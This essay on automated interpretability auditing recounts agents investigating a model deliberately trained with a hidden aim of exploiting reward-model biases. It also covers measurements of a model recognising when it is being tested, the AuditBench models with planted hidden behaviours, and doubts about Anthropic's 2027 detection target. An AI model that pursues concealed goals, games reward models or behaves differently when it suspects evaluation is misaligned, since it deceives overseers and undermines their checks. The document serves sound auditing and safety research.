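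AI agents can now carry out whole investigations. In 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an agent the model that secretly exploits supposed biases in reward models to investigate. The agent identified the underlying cause in 13 per cent of its investigations. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built on this test using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator, because it had no information about the paper that introduced the model with the hidden aim. That model had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases, then trained further to exploit 47 of them. Descriptions of the investigated model's activations helped Sonnet connect odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to the general idea of reward-model bias, but did not significantly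 increase the number of habits it found.

The agents sometimes did worse when they had more information. Those that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment comes from post-training, so when they had post-training data they mostly searched there. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. A human investigator might well make the same mistake, but copies of one agent will tend to make it together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

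Checking the results is harder than producing them. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Opus's instructions until its grades matched theirs, so that agreement does not show how accurately Opus graded the rest. The agents were also Claude models, so they and Opus might share blind spots.

The researchers in this exercise knew the right answer, whereas nobody knows it for an ordinary model. If ten independent investigations each have a 13 per cent chance of being right, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is, but someone still has to work out which. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and a system that writes thousands of plausible explanations would add to that risk.

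Automation could widen the gap. AI helps most where a program can check the result, and METR's estimate of faster progress concerns tasks of that kind. An engineer who uses AI to improve a coding model gets a test score within hours, but an explanation has to be checked with a series of partial tests, each of which leaves some alternative explanations possible. AI can write the code for those tests and suggest hypotheses, so interpretability research should speed up too. The gap would narrow only if interpretability sped up more than model development, and the published results give little reason to expect that yet.

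### Amodei's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also worried that AI was advancing too fast for the research to mature in time.

Anthropic has made progress on detecting when a model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in 16 evaluations. On 10 of them, descriptions of the model's activations suggested awareness in more than 5 per cent of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness. On 11 evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed about level. They caution that it is useful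 only for comparisons, and that a reading of 20 per cent does not mean the model believed it was in a test 20 per cent of the time.

Detecting "most" problems "reliably" is a much stronger claim. To support it, Anthropic would need to know what share of problems its tools miss and how often they raise false alarms. Researchers can measure these rates only for faults they have planted. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues planted faults on a larger scale in *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes helped an AI agent find the behaviours, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model and read its replies.

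Those faults were planted, and better interpretability tools may follow. But Amodei's target was for interpretability itself to detect most faults by 2027, which is less than a month away. The public evidence so far consists of some impressive individual cases, with no detection rate showing that interpretability can meet that target.
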